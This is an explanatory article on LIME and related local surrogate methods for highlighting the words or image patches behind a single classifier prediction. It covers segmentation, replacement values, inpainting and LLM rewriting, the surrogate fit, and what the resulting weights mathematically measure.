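# Explaining single predictions by highlighting words or image patches: how local surrogate explanations work and what they do not show about causes

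## What it means to explain one prediction by highlighting parts of the input

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a document, a photograph or a patient's record, and usually returns only a label or a probability. The person who has to act on that output cannot see what it was based on. One popular remedy is a second program that highlights the few words or image patches that count most, by some measure, towards that one output. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

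In the first example Ribeiro and colleagues give, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME shows the doctor three entries from the patient's history, each with a weight for its relative importance. Sneeze and headache appear in green, as evidence for the prediction, and "no fatigue" appears in red, as evidence against it. The doctor can use what she already knows about flu to decide whether to act on the prediction. If the list had included the patient's ID number, she would have had good reason to ignore the model. The researchers cite a real dataset in which the patient ID correlated heavily with the outcome to be predicted, a flaw that is very hard to spot from the raw data and predictions alone.

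### The 2016 definition

Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting "textual or visual artifacts that provide qualitative understanding of the relationship" between an input's components and the model's prediction.

An artifact here is something a person looks at. For text, it may be the document with a few words in colour, next to a small bar chart of their weights. For an image, it may be the picture with some patches visible and the rest greyed out. Because the artifact is meant for a reader, it can be accurate and still fail if the reader can't make sense of it. For example, an accurate table of ten thousand coefficients would not help a doctor understand the prediction.

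A component is a part of the input that a person can recognise and a program can keep or remove, such as a word or a patch of similar pixels. The model itself may compute with something different. A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, and an image classifier may use three colour values for each pixel. People can't easily interpret these numbers, so the explanation uses components instead, and whoever sets up the explanation has to choose them.

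"Qualitative understanding" is a fairly weak requirement. The doctor learns that sneezing counted for the flu prediction, that the absence of fatigue counted against it, and roughly which counted more. She does not learn how the model arrived at its number. The definition also does not require the listed components to account for the whole prediction.

### The model, the imitation and the neighbourhood

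The explainer treats the model as a black box, which means it only gives the model inputs and reads its outputs. LIME works the same way whether the model's internals are secret or are open to inspection but too complicated to follow.

LIME explains a number, which for a classifier is normally the predicted probability of one class. If there are several classes, each gets its own explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a photograph to which Google's Inception network, an image classifier, had assigned a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", and they obtained a different set of patches for each class. The guitar was acoustic, but the patches for "electric guitar" showed its fretboard, which makes the network's mistake understandable. A patch's importance is therefore always relative to a class, and a reader who loses track of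 which class can misread the picture.

LIME alters the input many times, records the black-box model's outputs, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to approximate them. This simple model is called the surrogate, and the weights shown to the user are its coefficients, not values taken from the black-box model. How well the large weight the doctor sees beside "sneeze" describes the flu model therefore depends on how closely the surrogate matches that model for records similar to this patient's, a property known as local fidelity. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) treats local fidelity as the primary goal of any local surrogate. However, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that a surrogate can match the model well on average and still be wrong in exactly the region that its own chosen components single out, which is where the user reads it.

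A local explanation covers one prediction and the inputs near it, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a classifier on a standard set of 150 iris flowers to separate the species *versicolor* from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*. Petal size mattered most, but *setosa* flowers differed from *versicolor* because their petals were smaller, and *virginica* flowers because their petals were larger. The global statement "petal size is important" is true of this classifier, but it leaves out that petal size works in opposite directions for different flowers. A local explanation shows the direction for one flower and holds only for that flower and similar ones, so a reader who applies the explanation for a *setosa* flower to a *virginica* will get the direction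 backwards.

These explanations are post hoc, meaning that people first train a model for accuracy and then try to make sense of its predictions. The alternative is a model that people can read by design, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a handful of variables. Credit scoring long relied on such models. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, describe a field that accepted only linear models with a few well-understood variables, even where more complicated ones predicted better. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still prefer readable models where feasible, but note that many modern systems, including large language models, have no known readable form, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Because a surrogate is separate from the model it explains, people always have to ask whether the two agree, a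 question that does not arise when a readable model serves as its own explanation.

### Four requirements and a concession

Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation method should be interpretable, locally faithful and model-agnostic, and should be able to give a global view of the model.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, argues that interpretability depends on the reader. A machine-learning practitioner may be able to follow a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), but a layperson will probably do better with a few weighted features. Even a linear model, usually considered readable, becomes unreadable when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, which is why LIME shows only a short list.

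Local fidelity means that an explanation matches the model near one input. This is a weaker requirement than matching the model everywhere, which would include matching it near each input, but it is much easier to meet. For complex models, nobody had found a way to make explanations that were faithful everywhere readable. However, features that are important near one input may be unimportant elsewhere, and vice versa.

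A model-agnostic method has to work on any model, so a user can compare quite different models with one tool. But the method ignores anything the user could learn from the models' internals.

The last requirement comes from a distinction between two kinds of trust. A doctor deciding about one patient needs to trust a prediction, while a hospital deciding whether to install the system needs to trust the model. For the hospital, "Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier", which introduced LIME, proposes explaining each prediction in a small, varied set. How far these local explanations amount to a global view depends on how well the set covers the cases the hospital will meet.

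Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the first two requirements conflict, because an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. A complete description of a large neural network is no use to a doctor, so the explanation is deliberately a short list of symptoms, which must leave something out.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe a three-way trade-off between how simple a local approximation is, how wide a range of inputs it covers and how accurate it is over that range. They compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for most everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Physicists know where those limits are, but a person looking at a highlighted word generally doesn't know where the surrogate breaks down. Mittelstadt and colleagues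 argue that a local approximation can reliably explain something only to people who understand its limits, and that it may mislead others.

That demand seems right, and the original method only partly meets it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how closely the surrogate matches the model on the altered inputs and showing the user the result. But a single score gives the doctor little idea which other patients the weight on "sneeze" would hold for.

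### Where the method came from and how far it has spread

Before LIME, Baehrens and colleagues explained single predictions using the gradient of the predicted probability. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of the class of interest for an input *x*, their explanation of the prediction for *x*₀ is the vector ∇*p*(*x*₀), with one entry for each feature. A positive entry means that a slight increase in that feature would raise the probability, and the entry's size measures how strongly. For classifiers that return only a label, they fitted a second classifier to imitate the original and used the second classifier's gradient, so explaining an imitation also predates LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues objected that the gradient is close to zero when a model is very confident, which makes its entries hard to interpret, and that the imitation had to match the original over the whole range of data, which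 makes it harder to match the original closely around any one input.

Martens and Provost instead explain a document's classification with a minimal set of words such that deleting all of them changes the predicted class. One web page in their study lost its "adult content" label after the removal of six words: "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense in this list because adult sites often greet visitors with a page asking them to confirm their age. Anyone can check this explanation by deleting the six words and running the classifier again, whereas no single deletion can settle whether a LIME weight is correct.

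LIME caught on. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the 2016 LIME article by 21 January 2025. Their survey covers nearly fifty adaptations. The original handled text, images and tables. Later versions extend it to time series, audio, graphs and questions about pictures, and some are built specifically for healthcare and one for archaeology. Most of the adaptations try to fix a weakness in the original. Knab and colleagues group these weaknesses into five kinds: explanations that are not specific enough to the input, surrogates that do not match the model, output that users find hard to interpret, results that change from run to run, and long computing times. About half of the adaptations have no public code, so practitioners who find an improved version often cannot use it.

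LIME is used less in current practice than its citations suggest, at least in medicine. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, found LIME in about 11 of 36 studies and SHAP in about 21. SHAP is a rival method that uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among all the components. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, another 2026 review, found that of 22 studies with explanation methods, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME.

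The broader practice of scoring parts of an input is still very common. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who work with post-hoc explanations, and 24 had used such a method in a recent project, naming 16 different techniques. About half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented. Fewer than a third cited rigorous research behind it, and 15 of the 34 said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. The respondents may not be typical, since people who like these tools are more likely to answer a survey about them. The research literature would not have helped them much. The same team had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and only 11% of the papers formally defined their goal. On a small hand-checked sample, the model's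 answers agreed with the researchers' 88% of the time. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has no consensus on what an explanation is.

The doctor who is shown three symptoms is in much the same position. When she sees "sneeze" in green, she might conclude that the flu probability would drop if the record did not mention sneezing, or that the model treats sneezing as a sign of flu in every patient. She might even take it as a fact about flu, although Martens and Provost insist that explaining how a model works is different from explaining how the world works. The wording of the original article somewhat encourages her to read a lot into the colour. Its definition mentions only a "relationship" between components and prediction, but the caption to the flu example says the highlighted symptoms "led to" the prediction, which is a claim about causes.

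## Dividing the input into components and deciding what removal means

Before LIME can give "sneeze" a weight, someone has to decide that "sneeze" is one of the parts of the patient's record and what the record looks like without it. Both decisions are easy for a short list of symptoms but not for a photograph, where different choices can produce different highlights for the same prediction by the same model.

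### Words, patches and table columns

For text, the components are the distinct words of the document. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) calls this set of words a local dictionary. If "not" occurs four times in a film review, it is one component with one weight, and LIME removes all four occurrences at once. That single weight has to cover both "not bad" and "not funny", even though "not" has opposite effects on the review's sentiment in the two phrases.

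A photograph has no ready-made parts, so a program first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. By default, LIME uses an algorithm called quickshift, which treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates (three for colour and two for position) and moves each point towards a neighbour in a denser region. Pixels that end up at the same dense spot form one patch. A photograph typically yields about a hundred patches. Quickshift does not identify objects, so a patch may cover half of a dog's ear and some of the sofa behind it.

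For tables, LIME usually cuts each numerical column into ranges. If a passenger is 22 years old, the component might be "age between 20 and 28", and it counts as removed when an altered row has an age outside that range. If the model treats 21-year-olds and 27-year-olds very differently, the explanation can't show it, because both ages fall in the same range.

LIME records each alteration as a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per component, where one means "keep" and zero means "remove". But an image classifier can't process a mask. It needs a picture, so LIME has to build one. Garreau and Mardaoui write this step as a formula. For a pixel *u* in patch *j*, the altered picture has the colour

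*x*ᵤ = *z*ⱼ*ξ*ᵤ + (1 − *z*ⱼ)*r*ᵤ

where *z*ⱼ is the mask's entry for the patch, *ξ*ᵤ is the pixel's original colour and *r*ᵤ is its replacement value. If *z*ⱼ is one, the pixel keeps its colour, and if *z*ⱼ is zero, it takes the replacement. For text, as Knab and colleagues describe in their survey, the program either deletes the removed words or puts a placeholder such as "UNK" in their place.

LIME fits the surrogate to the masks, but the black-box model receives the altered pictures, which contain things the masks leave out, such as the colour of the filled-in patch and the sharp outline around it. If that outline changes the model's prediction, LIME attributes the change to the missing patch.

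### What a list of patches cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a model that their method cannot explain, a classifier that labels photographs "retro" whenever they have a sepia tone. The presence or absence of patches can't express this rule, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. Replacing a patch with its mean colour keeps it sepia, so the classifier still predicts "retro" for every altered picture, and every patch gets a weight of about zero. A test of local fidelity would not reveal the problem, because a surrogate that always predicts "retro" would match the classifier perfectly on these pictures. Replacing patches with grey instead removes some of the sepia tone, and the weight probably spreads over many patches. The user would then see highlights all over the photograph and still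 not learn that the colour mattered.

Even when the evidence is in one place, its weight depends on how the program divides the image into patches. Garreau and Mardaoui worked this out for a very simple model, a detector that outputs one if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and zero otherwise. A patch that contains the whole shape gets a weight of about 1, but if the shape is spread over *p* patches, each gets about 1/2^(*p*−1), which is 1/8 for four patches. This happens because LIME removes about half the patches at random in each altered image. Once one part of the shape is gone, the detector outputs zero, and removing another part makes no difference. The four weights add up to 1/2, so a user who added them would still underrate the shape. Garreau and Mardaoui checked the prediction on a handwritten digit, with black as the replacement and five runs of 1,000 altered images each,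 and the measured weights agreed with it.

The same problem occurs with real photographs. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a network to detect malaria in pictures of blood cells, and it classified 96% of the test images correctly. They took 85 infected cells that the network had recognised, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and marked that sign by hand. For each cell, they measured how much the marked area overlapped with the patch that LIME ranked highest. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which is 1 when two areas coincide and 0 when they do not overlap.

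The average overlap was 0.52 with default quickshift patches and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed, an algorithm that makes small, even patches, for the same network and cells. However, Schallner and colleagues had tuned the alternatives to quickshift to maximise this score. When they tuned quickshift in the same way, its overlap rose to 0.89, so much of the difference came from the settings rather than the algorithm. They also expect small, even patches to do worse where the relevant features are large and irregular. Someone explaining a new kind of image would therefore have to choose and tune the segmentation again, and would need to know roughly where the evidence lies to do so.

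A newer approach uses a large model to draw the patches. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduced DSEG-LIME, which replaces quickshift with Segment Anything, a model trained on a very large collection of images to outline whatever is in a picture. Segment Anything often outlines a thing and its parts separately, such as a car and its doors. DSEG-LIME arranges these outlines in a tree, computes weights for the largest ones first, and can then split the most important into their parts if the user wants more detail. It drops outlines smaller than 500 pixels and assigns any leftover area to the nearest patch.

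Knab and colleagues compared five ways of making patches on 100 photographs, with settings that gave similar numbers of patches (about 21 per photograph). LIME highlighted up to three patches in each photograph. The researchers removed the highlighted patches and counted how often the predicted class changed. They also kept only the highlighted patches and counted how often the class stayed the same. Finally, 87 online participants rated explanations of 20 of the photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows these results for standard LIME next to the malaria overlaps.

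| Source of the patches | Malaria: overlap with marked area | Class changed without highlights (of 100) | Class kept with highlights alone (of 100) | Average user rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.52 (tuned: 0.89) | 33 | 68 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 43 | 71 | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 39 | 74 | 3.01 |
| Watershed | 0.98 | 44 | 79 | 2.59 |
| Segment Anything | not tested | 72 | 77 | 4.16 |

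The large jump from 33 to 72 fits what Garreau and Mardaoui found for the shape detector. LIME can remove the whole dog if it is one patch, but if the dog is split into six patches, removing three leaves a dog that the network may still recognise. Some of the gain may have come from the size of the highlights, since those from Segment Anything were somewhat larger (0.17 against 0.12 for quickshift on the size measure), and removing more of a picture is more likely to change its class. Watershed did slightly better on the reverse test.

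The user ratings are weaker evidence because participants judged how well a highlight fitted their own understanding of the predicted class. A cleanly outlined dog looks like a good reason to predict "dog" whether or not the network used the whole animal. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not match how the model works. If a network relies on the grass behind the dog's legs, or on the texture of a small area of fur, object-shaped patches make this harder to discover. DSEG-LIME may also do worse than the older algorithms on specialised images, where finding the meaningful parts takes expert knowledge.

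### What stands in for a removed patch

Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the removed patches. The LIME software by default fills each one with its own mean colour, which disturbs the picture less. But if a patch is already nearly uniform, filling it this way changes almost nothing. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that such a patch can get a weight near zero even though it is important for the prediction. For example, LIME would give hardly any weight to a plain blue sky, which could be decisive for a classifier of outdoor scenes.

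Choosing another colour doesn't reliably help. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight fixed replacement rules on a photograph that a network had classified as "band-aid". The rules included black, the mean colour of the whole image, the mean colour of the neighbouring patches and the median colour along the image's border. None made the band-aid the most important patch, although the network's gradient suggested that the band-aid did influence the prediction. Lindl and colleagues say such failures happen when the replacement is too close to the original colour, or when the outline of the filled patch reveals what was there, since a flat shape with the outline of a band-aid still looks rather like one.

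Every weight is therefore relative to whatever replaced the component. Saying that a patch matters means that the output differs, on average, between pictures with the patch and pictures with a particular flat colour in its place. The usual display doesn't show the user that colour.

### Altered inputs unlike the training data

Grey, black and mean-colour patches create a further problem. The network was probably never trained on anything like a picture in which half the patches are flat. LIME computes the weights from the network's outputs for such pictures, but these outputs may have little to do with how the network processes ordinary photographs.

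Lindl and colleagues address this with inpainting, in which a generative model fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. Their version of LIME, called LILI, removes the chosen patches and fills the gaps from the surroundings using an inpainting network named LaMa. To test realism, they compared 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 altered ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that an image classifier extracts from them. Mean-colour patches scored 30.5 and LILI scored 6.7, where a lower score is better. An earlier inpainting version of LIME, which used an older network, scored 56.5, so a poor inpainter can produce less realistic pictures than flat colour does.

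Inpainting can also fail by restoring the object that was removed. Quickshift patches tend to miss a thin strip along an object's edge, and LaMa can use that strip to redraw the object. In one photograph, LIME removed a patch containing three rose hips and the inpainter drew three rose hips back in, so the classifier's confidence stayed high. LILI therefore widens each hole by a few pixels. With eight extra pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the confidence dropped sharply.

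LILI improves realism more than it improves explanation quality. Lindl and colleagues cropped 100 photographs to the highlighted region and scored each crop on its size and how confidently the network still classified it, with lower scores being better. LIME averaged −1.63 and LILI's best setting averaged −1.82, but scores varied between photographs by considerably more than this difference. With eight extra pixels, the setting that removed the rose hips, LILI averaged only −1.69. LILI ranked the band-aid first, which none of the fixed colours did. An explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

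In LILI, the filling for a patch also depends on which other patches are missing. The inpainter fills a hole in a hedge with more hedge if the neighbouring patches are present, but may fill it with lawn if they are missing. This can help when an object covers two patches and disappears only if both are removed. But a zero in the mask no longer stands for one fixed replacement, so the patch's weight averages over several. The filling also depends on the inpainter's training data, which for LaMa consists of photographs of places and of celebrities' faces.

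### Missing words and fluent rewrites

Texts with missing words have the same weakness. Deleting two words turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", which a classifier trained on normal sentences may handle unpredictably. According to a comment in the source code of ferret, a library for explaining text classifiers, results from transformer language models differ depending on whether the program deletes words or masks them with a placeholder. Users of the library can choose either method.

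Some tasks no longer make sense when certain words are deleted. In relation extraction, a model receives a sentence with two marked nouns and has to name the relation between them. In "People have been moving back into downtown", the marked nouns are "people" and "downtown", and the relation is between a thing and its destination. If LIME deletes "downtown", there is no relation left to classify, and some models can't process the sentence because they need the position of both nouns. Beham (2024), in *Evaluating LIME-based explanations of Relation Extraction models*, changed LIME so that it always keeps the two nouns.

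Beham tested the change on 100 sentences and two models. Removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered a neural network's probability for its predicted class by 0.37 on average, compared with 0.22 for randomly chosen words. For a simpler statistical classifier, the falls were 0.38 and 0.26. She did not run the same test with unmodified LIME, so it is unclear how much the change improved the explanations. Because every altered sentence keeps the two nouns, the procedure also can't estimate what they contribute, even though a noun such as "bottle" may be the best clue that the relation is one between a container and its contents.

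A more ambitious fix is to have a language model fill the gaps. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) keep LIME's masks but have Claude Sonnet 4.5 replace the masked words with fluent text, leaving the other words unchanged. They instruct it to preserve the predicted label in half of the rewrites and to push the sentence towards a different label in the other half, so that the rewrites cover both sides of the classifier's decision. They use only 20 rewrites per explanation, which keeps the cost of calling the model low but leaves few data points for estimating a weight for every word.

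The method was tested on 150 sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly: 50 from film reviews, 50 from hateful or offensive posts, and 50 that were ungrammatical. Human annotators had marked the words that justified each label. The score is the chance that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one, so random weights would score about 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
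|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with deleted words | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrase) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM leads on all three tasks, although its scores of 0.6 to 0.7 are modest. Ordinary LIME's score of 0.255 means that it systematically ranked the marked words below the others. A method with no signal should score about 0.5, so the argument by Mihaila and colleagues that broken sentences provide no signal about grammar cannot explain the whole gap.

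Agreement with human annotators is also a questionable measure of an explanation, because annotators mark the words that would justify the label to a person. If a classifier has learned to rely on an irrelevant word, a correct explanation would highlight that word and score lower for it. LIME-LLM may have an advantage on such a test because the language model that rewrites the text was trained on a great deal of human writing and can itself identify the words that make a review negative. The method also directs the masks towards words that seem important in advance, such as strong sentiment words. Some of the agreement with the annotators could therefore come from the rewriter and not from the classifier.

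Fluent rewrites have a drawback because they change several things at once. The second row of the table comes from LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the whole text freely. Mihaila and colleagues attribute its low scores to paraphrases that alter syntax, vocabulary and tone together, so no one can tell which change affected the prediction. LLiMe also produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hateful or offensive posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

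Holding the kept words fixed reduces this confusion but does not end it. When LIME-LLM removes "good" from a review and the rewriter, told to reverse the label, writes "dreadful", the weight for "good" measures the effect of swapping a positive word for a negative one, which is larger than the effect of deleting "good". A language model that can guess a missing word from its neighbours may instead put back the same word or a synonym, like the inpainter with the rose hips. The word's weight then shrinks, however much the classifier relies on it. Mihaila and colleagues therefore forbid synonyms for important words in the label-changing rewrites.

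The choice of rewriter also affects the scores. When Mihaila and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps, the score on film reviews fell from 0.681 to 0.578. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.682 on film reviews, about the same as Claude, but 0.544 on ungrammatical sentences, compared with Claude's 0.598.

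## Fitting a simple model to altered inputs, and what its weights measure

Given the components and their replacement values, LIME can turn any mask into an input that the black-box model accepts. It must then choose which masks to try and convert the model's outputs into one weight per component. These steps are simple enough that researchers have derived the weights mathematically for several kinds of model.

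### The procedure

For a single prediction, LIME takes four steps:

1. Draw many random masks, by default 1,000 or more.
2. Build the altered input for each mask, run the black-box model on it and record the output.
3. Give each mask a proximity between 0 and 1. The more components a mask removes, the lower its proximity.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the masks, with each mask counting in proportion to its proximity.

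The linear model is the surrogate, and it has the form

*g*(*z*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂ + …

where *z*ⱼ is the mask's entry for component *j* and *β*ⱼ is that component's weight. The intercept *β*₀ is what the surrogate predicts when every component is missing. Each component adds the same amount whether or not the others are present, so this surrogate has no way to express a rule such as "these two words matter only together".

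Ribeiro and colleagues present the fit as one case of a more general problem. Out of some family of simple models, LIME should pick the model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the black-box model *f* near the input, the proximity *π* defines "near", and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. The family could consist of decision trees, with the depth of the tree as the penalty. In practice it nearly always consists of linear models, and the error is a weighted sum of squares:

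*L* = Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The sum runs over all the masks that LIME has drawn, and *f*(*z*) is short for the black-box model's output on the altered input. The proximity comes from an exponential kernel,

*π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²)

where *D* is the distance between the altered input and the original and *σ* is the bandwidth. At distance zero the proximity is 1, and it falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A small bandwidth makes it fall quickly.

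Ribeiro and colleagues limit the simple model to *K* non-zero weights by making the complexity penalty infinite for any model with more. Finding the best *K* components exactly would mean trying every combination, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 patches out of 100, so they use a shortcut they call K-Lasso. The Lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. As the penalty is relaxed, components enter the model a few at a time. K-Lasso uses this process to choose *K* components, then discards the Lasso's weights and fits new ones to the chosen components by least squares.

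The running time depends on the number of altered inputs and the speed of the black-box model, but not on how much data the model was trained on. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered inputs, took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one from the Inception image network took around 10 minutes.

### What the released software does

Anyone who installs LIME gets a somewhat different procedure from the published one. According to the documentation of the LIME package, the surrogate comes from ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights:

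Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + *λ* Σ *β*ⱼ²

Unlike the Lasso, ridge regression shrinks weights without setting them to zero. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that this shrinkage hardly matters at the default settings. The software sets *λ* to 1, while the first sum runs over thousands of altered texts, so the penalty is tiny by comparison, and Mardaoui and Garreau leave it out of their analysis. The Lasso path is only an option in the software, which by default selects components in other ways.

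The software also uses its own version of the kernel, exp(−*D*²/2*ν*²), where *ν* is the bandwidth. For text and images, *D* is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask that keeps everything. If a mask removes a fraction *t* of the components, this distance is 1 − √(1 − *t*). The proximity therefore depends only on how many components are missing, so removing a text's most important word gives the same proximity as removing one "the".

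| Default setting | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| How LIME draws a mask | Picks how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, then picks the words | Flips a fair coin for each patch | Draws a new value for each column and checks whether it falls in the original's range |
| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Bandwidth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |

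(The documentation gives the text bandwidth as 25, because the code multiplies the distance by 100.)

With a bandwidth of 0.25, a mask that removes a tenth of the components has a proximity of 0.98. Removing half lowers it to 0.50, and removing nine tenths lowers it to 0.02, so the default neighbourhood is fairly wide.

For images, the coin flips matter more than the kernel. If a photograph has 100 patches, nearly every altered version is missing between 35 and 65 of them. Versions missing ten or fewer almost never occur, and the kernel can't correct for this because it only reweights the versions LIME has drawn. The "local" surrogate for a photograph therefore describes how the network responds to pictures with about half their patches missing. With text, more of the altered versions stay close to the original. In a review with 50 distinct words, about one version in ten is missing five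 words or fewer.

### Three words and eight masks

Mardaoui and Garreau use a model small enough for a reader to follow the whole calculation. It outputs 1 if the text contains "food", or both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. Suppose the text consists of just these three words. There are then eight possible masks, and for simplicity we assume that all eight occur equally often and count equally.

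| Words kept | Model | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| everything | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| about | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| about, everything | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| food | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| food, everything | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| food, about | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| food, about, everything | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

Because the masks are balanced, the least-squares weight for a word is the model's average output over the four masks that keep the word, minus its average over the four that remove it. With "food" present, the model always outputs 1. With "food" absent, it outputs 1 in one case out of four, so the weight for "food" is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. For "about", the two averages are 0.75 and 0.50, which gives a weight of 0.25, and "everything" gets 0.25 by symmetry. Each word is present in half the masks, so the intercept is the model's overall average minus half the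 sum of the weights. The overall average is 0.625 and the weights sum to 1.25, so the intercept is 0.

Adding "food" changes the output from 0 to 1 in three of the four possible combinations of the other two words. Adding "about" changes it in only one, when "everything" is present and "food" is absent. A weight averages a word's effect over many altered texts, most of which look quite unlike the text the user wants explained.

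For the full text, the surrogate predicts 1.25, although the model outputs 1 and can never output more. The software also returns R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In this example, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared deviations of the model's outputs from their average add up to 1.875, so R-squared is 1 − 0.5/1.875, or about 0.73. Drawing more masks would not improve R-squared, because the fit already uses every possible mask and a linear surrogate can't represent "or" and "and".

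The explanation ranks the words correctly, with "food" at the top. But the weights don't show that "about" has no effect without "everything". A model that added 0.75 for "food" and 0.25 for each of the other two words would get the same three weights. R-squared would distinguish the two models, since it would be 1 for the additive one, but it would not show which words interact.

### What the weights settle on

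A fifty-word text has about a quadrillion possible masks, too many to try them all, so LIME uses a random sample and its weights vary from run to run. As the sample grows, the weights converge to fixed values that depend on the model, the input and the settings. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved this for linear models on tabular data in *Explaining the Explainer*. Mardaoui and Garreau then proved it for text, and Garreau and Mardaoui for images, both for any model with bounded outputs. All three analyses leave out the step that selects a few components.

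The image result is the easiest to read. When the bandwidth is very large, so that all masks count equally, the weight for patch *j* settles on

*β*ⱼ = (average output with patch *j* present) − (average output with patch *j* absent)

where both averages run over all the coin flips for the other patches. This is the same subtraction that gave 0.75 for "food".

It also explains why each patch gets a weight of about 1/2^(*p*−1) when the shape in the earlier detector spans *p* patches. When one of these patches is present, the other *p* − 1 are all present with probability 1/2^(*p*−1), and when it is absent, the detector always outputs 0. If the shape spans two patches, each gets a weight of about 1/2 instead of 1, even if only a sliver of the shape falls in the second.

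### Adding models together

If a model is the sum of two simpler models, its limiting weights are also the sum of theirs. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau checked this on the sum of two random forests and found that the weights added up, apart from sampling noise. The property applies to the full set of weights. If LIME first picks ten words for each model separately, the two shortened lists may not add up to the list for the combined model.

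With this property, the three-word example needs no table. Writing *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ for the presence of "food", "about" and "everything", the model is

*z*₁ + *z*₂*z*₃ − *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃

Each term outputs 1 only if all its words are present, like a shape detector. The first term gives "food" a weight of 1. The second gives "about" and "everything" 1/2 each, and the third subtracts 1/4 from the weight of each of the three words. The final weights are again 0.75 for "food" and 0.25 each for "about" and "everything".

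Those numbers assume the coin flips that LIME uses for images. For text, LIME first draws the number of words to remove, so the words are not removed independently. If one word remains, the altered text has probably lost fewer words than usual, and the chance that any other word also remains rises from 1/2 to about 2/3 in a long text. Simply comparing texts with and without a word would therefore attribute some of the other words' effect to it, but the fit corrects for this. With a large bandwidth and a long text, the weight approaches three times the difference between the model's average output when this word is present and the typical value of that average for the other words.

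In a long review that contains the three words, this limit is 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for "about" and "everything", and close to zero for all other words. Only the way of drawing masks has changed, not the model. Mardaoui and Garreau ran the software 100 times with its default settings on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, and the weights agreed well with their theoretical predictions for those settings.

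### Linear models

When the black-box model is linear, the surrogate's weights can be compared with the model's own coefficients. For images, at any bandwidth, the limiting weight of a patch is exactly the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel's original value and its replacement value. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests on a handwritten digit, a patch in one corner got a weight of zero even though the model had large coefficients there, because both the corner and the replacement colour were black.

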